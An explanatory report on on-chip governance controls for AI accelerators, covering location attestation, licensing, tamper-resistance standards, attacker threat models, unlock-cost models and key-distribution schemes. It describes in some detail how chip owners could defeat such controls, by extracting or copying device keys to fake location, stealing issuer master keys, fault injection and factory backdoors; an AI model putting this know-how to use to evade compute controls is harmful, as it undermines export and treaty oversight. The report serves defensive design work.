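# Tamper resistance and key management for on-chip controls on AI accelerators

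## What on-chip controls are and what tampering means

On-chip controls, which researchers also call hardware-enabled mechanisms, are functions that report on an AI accelerator or limit its use, even against the owner's wishes. They are built into the accelerator or the board that carries it. An AI accelerator is a chip specialised for training and running AI models; Nvidia's data-centre graphics processing units (GPUs) are the best-known kind.

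Much of the interest in on-chip controls comes from export law. The United States began restricting exports of advanced accelerators to China in October 2022. But according to *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security, neither the exporter nor the Commerce Department has a reliable way to learn who holds a chip once it has left the country. The paper recounts a reported case in which a smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips from a reseller, installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors, and then shipped them to China. A control on the chip would travel with it. Whether the control would still work on arrival depends on how hard the hardware is to tamper with, which cryptographic keys the chip holds, and who guards the keys that authorise it.

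### Three jobs

One job of an on-chip control is to report the chip's identity or location. To check location, a server at a known place sends the chip a message and times the reply. If a server in Kuala Lumpur gets a reply after 10 milliseconds (an illustrative figure), the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away, because light travels about 300 kilometres per millisecond and the signal has to go there and back. The chip therefore can't be in mainland China, which is farther away. The method gives a maximum distance, not an exact position, which is part of its appeal to owners who value privacy.

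On-chip controls can also report how a chip is used. Meters on the chip can count clock cycles, arithmetic operations or the data that passes to memory and to other chips, and a regulator can compare the totals with what a developer has declared. Accelerators already have such counters for debugging, but *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) notes that the user can reset them. A regulator would need meters that the owner cannot reset.

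The remaining job is to block unauthorised use. In the usual design, the chip needs a signed operating licence and stops or slows down when the licence expires. Intel's On Demand scheme already does something similar for commercial reasons, unlocking chip functions for customers who buy a licence. A blocking control can also limit how many chips can exchange data at high speed, which would hinder the training of very large models but allow small workloads.

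Some of these jobs are closer to working than others. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) assessed the feasibility of 20 mechanisms, including some that need no change to the chip, such as power metering and inspections. Ansari rated location checks that run in software as "near-term", and on-chip metering and hardware off-switches as still needing research and development. The first products and bills follow roughly that order. Wccftech reports that Nvidia has an opt-in service that shows customers which country their chips are running in, and CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* describes a US bill, the Chip Security Act, that could later make anti-tamper features or throttling mandatory.

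### Where the proposal came from

Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers introduced the phrase "on-chip governance" in CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* in January 2024. The idea was somewhat older, as the Center for Strategic and International Studies had discussed "digitizing" export controls in 2021. The RAND Corporation published its own study of hardware-enabled mechanisms ten days after the CNAS report. Aarne, Fist and Withers added an architecture in which every high-performance data-centre chip would have a hardened security module. The module would block the chip from operating unless its firmware was valid and up to date and, where the rules required a licence, the licence was current. They argued that most of the parts already existed. Apple uses on-chip mechanisms to keep unauthorised applications off the iPhone, and Google uses them to check remotely that its data-centre chips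 are uncompromised.

CNAS judged that commercial versions of these features do not typically defend against a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the hardware. It estimated that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years of work to close the gap. The main technical difficulty it named was adequate hardware security, especially making chips tamper-evident and tamper-proof.

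### The owner as attacker

Someone attacking an on-chip control normally has physical access to the chip, because the attacker may be the chip's owner. Most computer security assumes instead that the owner wants the protections to work and that the attacker is someone else, such as a thief, a remote intruder, or another customer on the same cloud server. CNAS therefore uses "adversary" for anyone who tries to circumvent the mechanism, including an ordinary company avoiding a regulation.

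Such an attacker can work on the chip directly for as long as it stays useful, and can buy others to practise on. The tools are getting cheaper. O'Gara and colleagues mention scanning electron microscopes, which can image a chip's circuits, and focused ion beams, which can alter them after manufacture. Chipmakers need the same equipment to find faults in their own products, so nobody can simply keep it off the market. Industrial-scale modification of AI hardware is also plausible. In November 2023 there were reports of assembly lines that rebuilt consumer graphics cards for use in data centres.

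Engineers have experience securing devices that an attacker physically holds, but much of the research concerns smart cards and microcontrollers, which draw little power. An accelerator draws hundreds of watts, runs at gigahertz speeds and may combine several pieces of silicon in one package. Some differences favour the defender, since smaller features and more layers of metal make a particular circuit harder to find. But protections proven on a smart card may not work on an accelerator, and O'Gara and colleagues note that existing anti-tamper techniques have had little testing on such chips.

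Outsiders have trouble establishing even what a current chip does. Nvidia's GPUs offer "confidential computing", which shields a customer's code and data from the operator of the machine. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) found specifications scarce and only one component, the GPU's kernel module, open to inspection, so it had to piece the design together from scattered disclosures. This secrecy may slow an attacker, but it also leaves a regulator relying on what the manufacturer says.

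### Keys, signatures and the start-up check

Suppose a manufacturer sells an accelerator to a data centre in Malaysia on condition that the chip stays there and runs only approved software. The manufacturer wants to check remotely that both conditions hold.

The simplest tool is a symmetric key, a single secret number that both sides hold and use to encrypt and decrypt. Symmetric encryption is fast, and Nvidia's H100 accelerator has dedicated circuits for a symmetric cipher called AES, which encrypt the traffic between the chip and its host computer. A symmetric key is awkward for proving identity to outsiders, because anyone who can check the chip's answers holds the same secret and could forge them. A regulator who wanted to check a million chips would also have to store a million secrets and protect them all from theft.

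A key pair avoids this. It is two mathematically related numbers, a private key that stays inside the chip and a public key that anyone may have. As far as anyone knows, ordinary computers cannot work out the private key from the public one at the key sizes in use. The chip can sign a message with the private key, and anyone can use the public key to confirm that the signature is genuine and the message unaltered. O'Gara and colleagues advise generating the pair on the device itself. If it is generated elsewhere and copied in, everyone has to trust that the original was deleted.

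The manufacturer can now ask the Malaysian chip to account for itself. It sends a nonce, a number that it will use only once. The chip combines the nonce *n* with a statement *m* of its identity and the software it runs, and computes a signature with its private key *sk*:

*s* = Sign(*sk*, (*m*, *n*)).

The manufacturer accepts the signed statement, called an attestation, only if Verify(*pk*, (*m*, *n*), *s*) returns true, where *pk* is the chip's public key. Without the nonce, the data centre could record one valid reply and replay it for years after the chip was gone.

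The manufacturer, or a regulator, must also check that *pk* belongs to a real accelerator and not to a program on somebody's laptop. They usually rely on a certificate, a statement signed by the manufacturer that links the public key to a genuine chip. Nvidia supplies the certificates used in attestation through a public web service, Device Identity Services.

A chip can also use digital signatures to check that its software is approved. Firmware is the low-level software that starts a chip and controls its basic functions, and an on-chip control may consist largely of firmware. Under secure boot, the manufacturer signs the firmware with its own private key, and the chip verifies the signature before running it. The Linux kernel documentation page *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* describes the sequence for Nvidia GPUs. Software on the host computer gives a small security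 processor the firmware's location in memory, a hash (a short fingerprint of the file), a public key and a signature. The security processor starts the firmware only if the signature is valid.

A public key that arrives with the firmware can't by itself prove that the firmware is genuine, because an attacker could supply both the firmware and a matching key. The chip must compare the key with a value fixed inside it. One-time fuses, tiny elements in the silicon that the manufacturer can set once and nobody can reset, can hold that value. Ansari, citing the RAND study, says the H100 has keys fused in at manufacture that anchor both its secure boot and its attestation. Fuses can also keep an irreversible count of the licences a chip has used, with one fuse blown for each licence.

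The two keys in the example need different protection. The chip's own private key must stay secret. The manufacturer's public key can be known to anyone, but nobody must be able to replace the copy inside the chip. A fuse stores a value permanently, but without further protection it does not stop someone with a microscope from reading that value.

### Three ways of failing

If the Malaysian data centre wants to evade its conditions, it can alter the check. Every check ends in a decision whether to run, and an owner who can force that decision doesn't need a key. The owner can also replace the stored public key with their own, so that the chip accepts whatever they sign, or interfere with the meter that determines when a licence has run out or the circuit that then slows the chip down. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) acknowledges that a sophisticated physical attack on a single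 point of failure may defeat an off-switch in firmware, and proposes thousands of separate hardware checks on each chip instead. Physical alterations generally have to be repeated on every chip, whereas a software flaw that lets the owner bypass the check may be usable on all chips of the same design.

If the data centre can read the chip's private key, it can also load the key into another device, leave that device in Malaysia to answer the server in Kuala Lumpur, and ship the accelerator wherever it likes. The manufacturer would still receive prompt replies with valid signatures, so it would have no reason for suspicion. O'Gara and colleagues write that successful location checking requires private keys "which cannot be read by chip owners". A stolen key lets the thief impersonate every chip that uses it, so the damage is limited to one chip only if each chip has its own key.

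An attacker can instead steal a private key from the issuer, the manufacturer or authority that signs licences and firmware. Anyone who holds that key can sign a licence for the Malaysian chip, or firmware that omits the control, and the chip will accept either because the signature is valid. A physical inspection would find nothing, because nobody has opened the chip. The stolen key can be used to forge licences or firmware for every chip that accepts it, and better chip hardware would not have prevented the theft.

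An owner may get around a control without tampering with the chip. O'Gara and colleagues describe developers who split a large job among several data centres so that no single total looks suspicious, or who add irrelevant computation to disguise it. If a location check assumes typical internet delays rather than the speed of light, an owner can make a chip seem nearer than it is by renting a private fibre line. Tamper protection does not prevent these methods, so the rule and its measurements have to be designed to counter them.

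### Four terms for tampering

O'Gara and colleagues use "anti-tamper" for any measure that makes physical tampering more difficult, and define four narrower terms.

| Term | Meaning | For the chip in Malaysia |
|---|---|---|
| Tamper-resistant | Raises the cost of tampering beyond the budget of some relevant attackers, but not all | The data centre cannot afford the attack; a government laboratory can |
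| Tamper-proof | Puts tampering beyond the capability and budget of every relevant attacker | Nobody on the list of expected attackers can do it |
| Tamper-evident | Does not prevent tampering, but lets an inspector notice it quickly and cheaply | A visiting inspector sees that someone has opened the casing |
| Tamper-respondent | Acts on detected tampering | Opening the casing erases the chip's keys |

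"Tamper-resistant" and "tamper-proof" refer to different levels of difficulty for an attacker. "Tamper-evident" and "tamper-respondent" describe what happens when someone attempts an attack, and a single enclosure can be both tamper-evident and tamper-respondent.

Whether a chip is tamper-proof depends on which attackers are considered relevant. A chip is tamper-proof if the cost of a successful attack exceeds the budget of every attacker on a given list, and tamper-resistant if it exceeds the budgets of only some of them. Suppose a chip costs $2 million to break, a reseller can spend $200,000 and a state agency can spend $50 million (all three figures are illustrative). The chip is tamper-proof if the list contains only the reseller, but tamper-resistant if the list also includes the agency. An engineer therefore cannot build a "tamper-proof" control, and a laboratory cannot test one, unless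 the specification names the attackers.

Full tamper-proofing may also be more than the purpose requires. CNAS points out in the working paper that enclosures can deter tampering without being tamper-proof if an attack is expensive enough or risks destroying the chip. Ansari argues that the right standard is tamper evidence, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors verify what states declare about their nuclear material. *Secure, Governable Chips* likewise treats tamper evidence as the feasible next step, and full tamper-proofing as a later one that would make inspections less necessary.

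Tamper evidence depends on inspections and on what happens between them. The smuggler in Malaysia had the chips in their racks during the inspection and moved them afterwards. Where inspectors cannot return, the chip itself has to provide the protection. According to the working paper, the H100's confidential computing cannot protect against attackers with physical access, whether they are insiders at an American data centre or foreign buyers of smuggled chips.

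## Deciding which attackers the control must withstand

Anyone who specifies an on-chip control has to begin by listing the attackers it must withstand. The resulting security target should specify who the attackers are, whether they fear detection, how many chips they must unlock to get what they want, and how long the control has to hold. (Unlocking a chip means making it work without the required authorisation.) For the data centre in Malaysia, the target might be that a reseller who wants to stay undetected and can spend $20 million must not be able to unlock 1,000 chips within five years of sale. These figures are illustrative.

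The five-year figure has some basis. *Part II* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) of a series on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEGs), in which an auxiliary processor inside a secure enclosure checks what an accelerator does, cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI. The estimate implies that a generation of accelerators stops being useful for frontier AI development 2.7 to 3.9 years after its successor launches, so the control on a chip sold a year before that launch would have to withstand attack for up to 4.9 years. Old chips would matter for longer if the world's stock of computing power grew more slowly than it has recently, and they may also matter for longer to buyers who cannot get new ones. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its V3 model on Nvidia's H800, which has about half the chip-to-chip bandwidth of the H100, because export controls kept it from getting the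 H100.

### Whether the attacker fears detection

In the CNAS report, Aarne, Fist and Withers distinguish three contexts. In a minimally adversarial context, attackers will spend little and strongly want to avoid discovery. In a covertly adversarial context, they will spend substantial sums but still want to avoid discovery. In an openly adversarial context, they will spend very large sums and do not care whether they are discovered.

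Petrie and Aarne treat a company under domestic regulation as a covert attacker. It can trust only a few employees with the secret, because any of them might blow the whistle. If inspectors visit at random, it can alter only as many chips as it could plausibly report lost. In the Volkswagen scandal, one of the larger known cases of this kind, dozens of employees helped cheat on emissions tests. A state that wants to appear to honour a treaty is also a covert attacker, but it could assign hundreds of specialists, since its security services already do such work. Once it has openly broken the treaty, it might assign thousands.

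An attacker with a small budget may still not care about leaving evidence of tampering. A smuggler hides from customs officers, but once the chips are in a building that no inspector will ever enter, the smuggler can break a seal without consequence. Protections for diverted chips should therefore be chosen for a context close to openly adversarial. The context can also change during a chip's life, as when a state leaves a treaty, so the specification has to cover the worst context that its author expects the control to withstand.

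Some attackers on the list may not own the chip. Petrie and Aarne point out that a spy who wants the weights of a valuable model may need to compromise only one device. A chip that adequately resists mass unlocking could therefore still fail against the spy. James Petrie's security goals in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* also protect the owner from the control by requiring that nobody be able to use the off-switch to lock out legitimate users, smuggle data off the chip or corrupt its calculations.

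### Budgets and skills

Petrie designs mainly against a well-funded non-state group that has considerable hardware expertise and works in secret, such as a project with $1 billion. A more ambitious target is to also withstand a state that holds the chips and openly tries to unlock them. Such a state may have helped design or manufacture the chip, and it may know of unpublished weaknesses in the cryptography. In either case, the aim is to prevent unauthorised use of 10,000 or more chips.

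Ansari sorts attackers into three tiers by what they can realistically do. The first tier is commercial actors, who mostly attack logic by looking for weak secure boot or a flaw in the licence check, or by rearranging their workloads to avoid notice. Existing techniques can in principle stop them. The second tier is well-resourced non-state groups in permissive jurisdictions. They can buy equipment that infers secrets from a circuit's power use or disturbs its voltage to make a check fail, but Ansari expects them to attack selected chips rather than operate on an industrial scale. The third tier is states with semiconductor failure-analysis laboratories, which can open chips, probe them and edit their circuits. Ansari worries more that a state could plant a backdoor during design, packaging or fabrication, which would then appear in an entire production run.

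These classifications differ on an important case. Petrie's billion-dollar project belongs in Ansari's second tier because it is not a state, but Petrie expects it to unlock chips at scale, while Ansari expects attackers in that tier to be selective. A private group with enough money can buy much of the equipment a state laboratory uses, so a specification that gives the attacker's budget is more useful than one that only calls the attacker a "non-state actor".

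Which attacker capabilities matter also depends on the design. Power measurements can expose a secret key, but Petrie's main design stores only a public key on the chip, so it has no secret to expose. An attacker could still threaten it by disturbing the voltage to make the licence check malfunction.

### What it costs to unlock many chips

Suppose an attacker spends *F* to find a method and then *c* to apply it to each chip. Unlocking *N* chips costs

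*F* + *N*·*c*.

Let *g* be the attacker's gain per chip, which is the value of an unlocked chip to the attacker minus the price paid for the locked chip. The attack is profitable when *N*·*g* exceeds *F* + *N*·*c*. If *g* is larger than *c*, this happens once *N* exceeds *F* / (*g* − *c*).

In an example with illustrative figures throughout, an attacker can gain $20,000 per chip in two ways. In a per-device attack, technicians work on every chip, with *F* = $50 million and *c* = $5,000. In a master-key theft, the attacker steals one secret that unlocks all the chips, with *F* = $200 million and *c* close to zero.

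| Chips unlocked | Gain | Cost of per-device attack | Cost of master-key theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $20 million | $55 million | $200 million |
| 10,000 | $200 million | $100 million | $200 million |
| 30,000 | $600 million | $200 million | $200 million |
| 100,000 | $2 billion | $550 million | $200 million |

The per-device attack becomes profitable at about 3,300 chips, and stealing the key becomes profitable at 10,000. The per-device attack is cheaper up to 30,000 chips. Above that, stealing the key is cheaper, and for 100,000 chips it costs $350 million less.

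If the cost of attacking each chip (*c*) is greater than the gain from unlocking it (*g*), the per-device attack never pays, however many chips are attacked. With a gain of $20,000 and a cost of $25,000, the attacker loses $5,000 on every chip, even if the method cost nothing to develop. The aim of physical protection is therefore to push the cost per chip above the gain.

Designers can make attacks more expensive by making them unreliable. Petrie and Aarne list the success rate among the factors that decide whether a hardware attack scales, along with the availability of equipment and the time and money that each modification takes. Suppose each attempt costs $5,000 and half of all attempts destroy a chip that cost the attacker $15,000. On average, each unlocked chip then takes two attempts and one ruined chip, or $25,000 in total. Petrie's off-switch relies partly on this effect. It places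 the security circuits right beside circuits that the chip needs, so trying to alter the security circuits risks breaking the chip.

Raising *c* does nothing against a stolen master key, a software flaw shared by every chip or a backdoor added at the factory, because these attacks have a large *F* but almost no *c*. With a million chips in service and a gain of $20,000 on each, stealing the master key would have to cost more than $20 billion to be unprofitable. It is easier to reduce *N*, for instance by using a different authorisation key for each batch of chips, as Petrie suggests. If stealing each key cost $200 million, theft would be unprofitable as long as each key covered fewer than 10,000 chips.

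### Where the model can mislead

A state may not care what a chip would fetch on the black market. O'Gara and colleagues warn that covert evasion could bring significant economic or military advantages. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* describes extreme incentives to cheat on an agreement to restrict superintelligence, especially for nations that believe others are cheating. These gains may not grow in proportion to the number of chips. A cluster could be worth little to the state until it is large enough for the intended training run, and then worth a great deal.

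According to Petrie and Aarne, DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 chips in 56 days, whereas Meta used 16,000 H100s for Llama 3. Unlocking 2,048 chips by the per-device attack above would cost about $60 million and add only $41 million to their resale value, so a smuggler would not do it. A state that wanted the model might consider $60 million cheap. A control that met Petrie's target of keeping attackers below 10,000 chips would still allow a 2,048-chip training run. Whoever writes the target should first decide what use of the chips they want to prevent, and then work out how many chips that use takes. The number will change as chips and training methods improve.

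When the attacker's gain is not money, their budget is a better measure. To keep a $1 billion project below 10,000 chips, with *F* still at $50 million, the cost per chip would have to exceed $95,000. That is nearly five times the $20,000 that would deter a reseller at any scale.

The model also assumes that every attacker must pay *F*. In practice, the people who find a method can sell it, publish it or take it to their next employer, and Petrie and Aarne expect some companies to buy information about firmware flaws. The next attacker's *F* is then near zero. In the example, a $5,000 attack that used to need 3,300 chips to break even would be profitable from the first chip. A high cost of discovery therefore protects chips only until the method spreads, and a method worth money to many people would be hard to keep secret for five years.

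The cost per chip, *c*, also falls as technicians gain practice, ruin fewer chips and build better tools. Suppose the first chip costs $60,000 to unlock, and the cost falls by 10 per cent each time the number of unlocked chips doubles. It drops below $20,000 at around the 1,400th chip, and the whole project, including the $50 million for the method, breaks even at about 14,000 chips. An evaluator who measured the cost on only the first few chips would have concluded that the attack could never break even. The test therefore has to estimate what the attack would cost a practised team.

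An attacker who can afford to unlock every chip may still take too long to do it. Ten workstations that each unlock one chip a day would need 1,000 days, or 2.7 years, to unlock 10,000 chips, and by then the chips might be too old for frontier work. But a hundred workstations would finish in 100 days, so the specification should assume an unlocking rate that matches the attacker's budget.

### Which standard of assurance to require

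For an attacker who fears detection, the model needs another term. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a working draft on verifying AI agreements between rival states, takes a rule from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell: cheating stops being worthwhile when the chance of detection times the penalty exceeds the expected gain. If *q* is the chance of detection and *L* the loss that would follow, the attack is worthwhile only when

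*N*·*g* > *F* + *N*·*c* + *q*·*L*.

The per-device attack on 100,000 chips earns the attacker a net $1.45 billion. If the chance of detection is 50%, a penalty above $2.9 billion would make the attack unprofitable on average. Tampering with more chips gives inspectors more chances to find an altered one, so *q* should rise with *N*. The last term is zero for an open attacker.

Ansari argues that the standard for treaties should be tamper evidence rather than full tamper-proofing. Commercial and non-state attackers respond to cost, so the hardware only has to make evasion more expensive than compliance. A state can afford to break individual chips, but Ansari considers it economically implausible that even a highly capable state would edit or probe thousands of them one by one. Against a state, the protections therefore only have to ensure that tampering leaves traces, which the treaty's inspectors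 could find by examining chips, cutting samples open or comparing the chips with a registry.

The argument depends heavily on the claim about thousands of chips, but Ansari gives no cost per chip to support it. At the illustrative $5,000 per chip, the work on 10,000 chips would cost $50 million, which a state could probably afford. Petrie and Aarne are less confident than Ansari. They think a state that had openly broken a treaty could systematically disable the controls on many accelerators, if the success rate and costs allowed it. The assembly lines that rebuilt consumer graphics cards in 2023 also suggest that delicate work on thousands of boards is possible, although removing a memory chip is much easier than altering a circuit inside an accelerator. Until someone measures *c* on a real accelerator, it would be unwise to base a treaty on the assumption that *c* is enormous.

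Tamper evidence is also weaker against attacks that leave the chip untouched, such as forging a licence. Inspectors could in principle find a factory backdoor by imaging sampled chips, but *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* describes a demonstrated kind of backdoor that adds no circuits and is nearly impossible to find even with an electron microscope. The same draft points out that a state can rehearse an attack in secret on replicas, and try it on a monitored system only when it works reliably. If inspectors find an anomaly, the state can blame a malfunction. Deterrence then depends on an agreed procedure for telling faults from cheating, and on false alarms being rare enough for the inspectors' accusations to be believable.

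Petrie and Aarne think that a system is secure enough if the drawbacks of evading it outweigh the benefits for most actors in most circumstances. They cite the Biological Weapons Convention, which they say made secret violations less attractive through impromptu inspections. The example is awkward because the convention has no formal verification regime and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme after joining it. The Soviet programme shows that a treaty without reliable detection can fail to deter a determined state.

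Tamper evidence is useful only if inspectors can examine the chips. The International Atomic Energy Agency works with the consent of the states it inspects and, as Ansari notes, cannot disable a nuclear facility remotely. If a government expels the inspectors, nobody will see the evidence of tampering. Petrie and Aarne therefore argue that tamper evidence is enough if a state only has to show what its chips did in the past, but not if it promises how they will behave in future, even after it changes its mind. In that case, an attempt to tamper must permanently disable the chip before the attacker can bypass the control or extract the chip's keys.

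That stronger standard also has drawbacks. O'Gara and colleagues warn that false alarms from tamper-responsive enclosures could disrupt training, since even a low rate per chip adds up across a cluster of thousands. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) adds that coolant and high-speed links must pass through the walls of any sealed enclosure.

The *flex HEGs memo* (2024) described local compliance checks that, on sufficiently secure chips, would remove the need for chip registries, location tracking and even human inspections. More recent proposals rely less on the chip. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* doubts that full protection against a highly capable state will arrive soon, if ever, and assumes that cameras, sensors or guards watch the equipment throughout its use. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* likewise treats physical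 security as a prerequisite and does not rely solely on seals or signing keys. But guards, like inspectors, need the host state's permission. They can strengthen a treaty while it lasts, but the chips still need tamper response in case the state expels them.

The choice of standard therefore depends as much on the attacker's access as on their skill. The targets below are examples, not recommendations from these works.

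| Setting | Attacker | What the control must prevent | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic reporting rule | A company that fears whistleblowers | Undetected tampering with more than a few hundred chips | Tamper evidence with occasional inspections |
| Treaty with inspectors present | A state acting in secret | Undetected use of enough chips for a prohibited training run | Tamper evidence with continuous monitoring |
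| Treaty after a state withdraws | A state acting openly | Unlocking of that many chips before other states can respond | Tamper response that permanently disables the chip |
| Chips diverted by smugglers | A reseller beyond the reach of inspectors | Profitable unlocking at any scale | Tamper response, with a cost per chip above the resale gain |

A manufacturer that sells one design for use in several of these settings has to meet the most demanding target among them. Correcting a mistake later could be very expensive. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that fixing flawed security features could mean replacing millions of chips.

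## Choosing which keys each chip holds

The keys a maker puts in each chip largely determine whether an attacker who has opened one chip must start again on the next or can already unlock the rest. In the cost model *F* + *N*·*c*, the attacker pays *c* for every chip in the first case and only once in the second. The choice of keys is hard to correct after manufacture. GCVE's *tid-220*, an entry in a public catalogue of threats, describes this problem for hardware roots of trust, the components on which a chip's other protections rely. Because the root is immutable to protect its keys, nobody can replace those keys if the root is flawed.

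### Five ways to distribute keys

Suppose the manufacturer in the Malaysian example makes a million chips. It wants to license them, check their identity remotely and, if necessary, revoke a single chip, meaning refuse it while the others keep working.

The cheapest arrangement is to put the same secret in every chip. The maker generates a random number *K*, builds it into a production run of a million chips and keeps a copy. It authenticates each licence with a tag computed from *K*, and a chip proves that it is genuine by computing a similar tag on a nonce. Anyone who reads *K* out of one chip can forge licences for all one million chips and impersonate any of them. The maker can't revoke only the compromised chip, because the other 999,999 use the same secret.

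Secret Network, a blockchain that offers private transactions, relied on Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX), a processor feature that runs code in a protected area called an enclave. The network gave every enclave the same key. After researchers compromised that key, SGX.Fail's *How Stuff Gets eXposed* warned users that their past transactions might be exposed.

The maker can limit the damage by deriving a different key for each chip from a master key *M* and the chip's serial number *i*:

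*K*(*i*) = *H*(*M*, *i*).

*H* is a one-way function, which is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. The factory writes only *K*(*i*) into chip *i*. When the chip contacts the maker, the maker recomputes the key from the serial number, so it needs no database of keys. An attacker who opens the chip learns *K*(*i*), but can't use it to find the master key *M* or any other chip's key. Anyone who steals *M* from the maker can compute every key, including those of chips not yet built. *M* also has to stay out of the chips, because if each chip stored *M* and derived its own key, all the chips would again share one secret.

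The maker doesn't need a master key if the factory generates a separate random key for each chip, writes it into the chip and stores a copy. A thief who steals the copies compromises every chip they cover, but not chips made later. The theft may be easy once the thief is inside, since a million 256-bit keys take up only 32 megabytes. The maker should therefore keep copies only of the keys it needs to use itself. According to heise online's *Intel encryption technology SGX*, Intel stores each processor's provisioning key, which SGX uses for attestation, in a hardware security module (HSM), a protected device that uses keys without revealing them. Intel keeps no copy of the sealing key, which encrypts data for that one processor.

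A chip that only has to check licences can hold just the issuer's public key. The issuer signs each licence with the matching private key, which the chip never holds. Opening the chip therefore reveals no secret, although the chip's owner may still be able to alter the check. Anyone who steals the private key can license every chip that holds the matching public key.

For identity checks, each chip can have a private attestation key, with a matching public key that the maker certifies. An attacker who extracts the private key can impersonate that one chip. Stealing the maker's list of public keys doesn't help an attacker, but stealing the key that signs the certificates lets them certify new keys and make any number of laptops look like genuine accelerators. They still can't sign as an existing chip, so a verifier with a complete list of the public keys certified at the factory could reject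 the new ones.

| What the chip holds | What one opened chip gives an attacker | What a theft from the issuer gives an attacker | Can the issuer revoke one chip? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One secret shared by all chips | Licences and identities for every chip | The same | No |
| A key derived from a master key and the serial number | Licences and identity for that chip | The keys of all chips, including future ones | Yes, until the master key leaks |
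| An independent key, with a copy at the issuer | Licences and identity for that chip | The keys of all chips in the stolen database | Yes, until the database leaks |
| The issuer's public key only | No secret, but perhaps a chance to alter that chip's check | Licences for every chip that accepts the key | Yes, if each licence names a chip |
| A private attestation key, certified by the maker | The identity of that chip | Certificates for invented chips | Yes, by rejecting its certificate |

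### Why a licence check needs no secret

A chip checks a licence using its signature and the issuer's public key. None of these has to be secret, so an attacker who images every circuit on the chip learns nothing that helps forge a licence. The chip's designers only have to stop the owner from changing the key or the check.

By contrast, a chip needs a secret to prove its identity. Without one, anyone with complete drawings of the chip could write a program that gave the same answers, and a remote verifier couldn't tell the two apart. Location checks and usage reports therefore require the chip to hide a secret from whoever possesses the chip.

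An issuer can still refuse a particular chip even if it isn't sure who is asking for a licence. Suppose each licence contains a serial number, and each chip compares it with a number fixed in its own circuits. The owner of stolen chip 501 could claim to have chip 502, but the licence would work only in chip 502. The issuer can therefore refuse chip 501 by no longer signing licences for it, though it won't know where the chip is.

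This works only if the licence identifies the chip. In the main design in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, each security block sends out a random nonce and accepts a licence signed for that nonce. The issuer can't tell from the nonce alone which chip produced it, so the owner of a refused chip could pass its nonces to a customer in good standing, who would request the licences. Petrie also describes a variant that builds the nonce from a unique block number and a counter. This is meant to avoid relying on a random number generator, but it would also let the issuer refuse licences by block number.

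A chip that has to both identify itself and authenticate licences should use a separate key for each. If it uses one symmetric key for both, an attacker who extracts that key can impersonate the chip and also license it indefinitely. Using a separate public key for licences prevents this, because the attacker can't forge a licence with the stolen identity key.

A large quantum computer could break the common public-key signature schemes, so Petrie suggests adding some blocks that use symmetric encryption, each with its own 256-bit key. If a million chips each had 10,000 such blocks, the issuer would have to protect ten billion keys, or about 320 gigabytes. He also proposes blocks that use no cryptography. Each of these shares 10,000 secret bits with the issuer, and each licence must reveal 50 of them, which the block picks at random. After about 100 licences, an eavesdropper could know half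 of the bits and would need some 33 million guesses to forge the next licence, which would take about a year at one guess per second.

Adding these blocks does not make the chip easier to attack, as long as the chip requires every kind of block in order to run. An attacker who stole the symmetric keys would still have to defeat the public-key blocks. If the chip accepted either kind of licence instead, the attacker could choose the weaker one.

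Petrie would wire the public key into the circuit itself, which leaves less room for mistakes or sabotage than writing it into the chip after manufacture. But this makes it more expensive to follow his advice to use a different authorisation key for each batch, because the key would be part of the pattern used to print the chip, and the pattern would have to change with each batch. A compromise would be to wire in several public keys and use a fuse to select one for each batch, but the fuse would then need as much protection as the keys.

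### What a copied device key allows

If a data centre in Malaysia copies a chip's private key onto a small computer, it can ship the accelerator abroad and leave the computer behind to answer location checks. The verifier will then record the chip as being in Malaysia because the key is still there.

Copying a key to cover for a smuggled accelerator is worthwhile only if the accelerator survives. Positive Technologies' *Last barrier destroyed, or compromise of Fuse Encryption Key*, an article by the security researcher Mark Ermolov, explains that an electron microscope can reveal the values burnt into a chip's fuses, but that the examination destroys the chip. If the fuses hold unencrypted keys, the attacker can then emulate the destroyed chip in online services that check for genuine hardware. This is useless to the smuggler, but it could be very useful to a thief who wants a developer's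 server to release model weights that it sends only to genuine accelerators.

Attackers can also copy keys without destroying anything. Unmitigated Risk, a security blog, reports that the TEE.Fail researchers built a $1,000 device that monitored memory traffic to extract attestation keys from Intel server processors, which let them forge attestations. Intel replied that its memory encryption does not protect against such attacks and that it did not plan to issue a vulnerability number.

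A verifier can look for copied keys by checking whether one identity appears in two places. Suppose servers in Kuala Lumpur and Frankfurt challenge the same identity at the same moment, and each gets a reply after 10 milliseconds. Each reply must have come from within 1,500 kilometres of the server that received it, but the cities are about 10,000 kilometres apart, so two devices must hold the key. The challenges have to be close together in time, because otherwise the owner could claim that the chip was flown from one place to the other.

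Counters can reveal copies that are close to each other. If the chip includes a rising count in each statement it signs, the original and the copy will eventually sign different statements with the same count. To notice this, verifiers have to pool their records and link each chip's statements over time. That gives them a history of the chip that its owner may not want them to have.

Neither method works if only the copy replies. The computer in Malaysia can answer every challenge while the smuggled accelerator answers none, so the verifier sees one identity in the right place. Requiring licences doesn't help much, because the computer can use the copied key to request a licence for the accelerator, and the owner can forward the licence abroad. Searching for duplicates therefore stops an owner from using one stolen identity for many chips at once, but not from copying a separate key for each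 smuggled chip. To hide 1,000 missing accelerators, the owner has to extract 1,000 keys, so the cost of each extraction still matters.

The verifier could make the deception more expensive by adding a calculation that only a full accelerator can finish in time, so the owner would need a real accelerator in Malaysia to answer the challenge. But that accelerator could answer for many missing chips in turn unless the verifier challenged all of them at once, which would interrupt the data centre's work.

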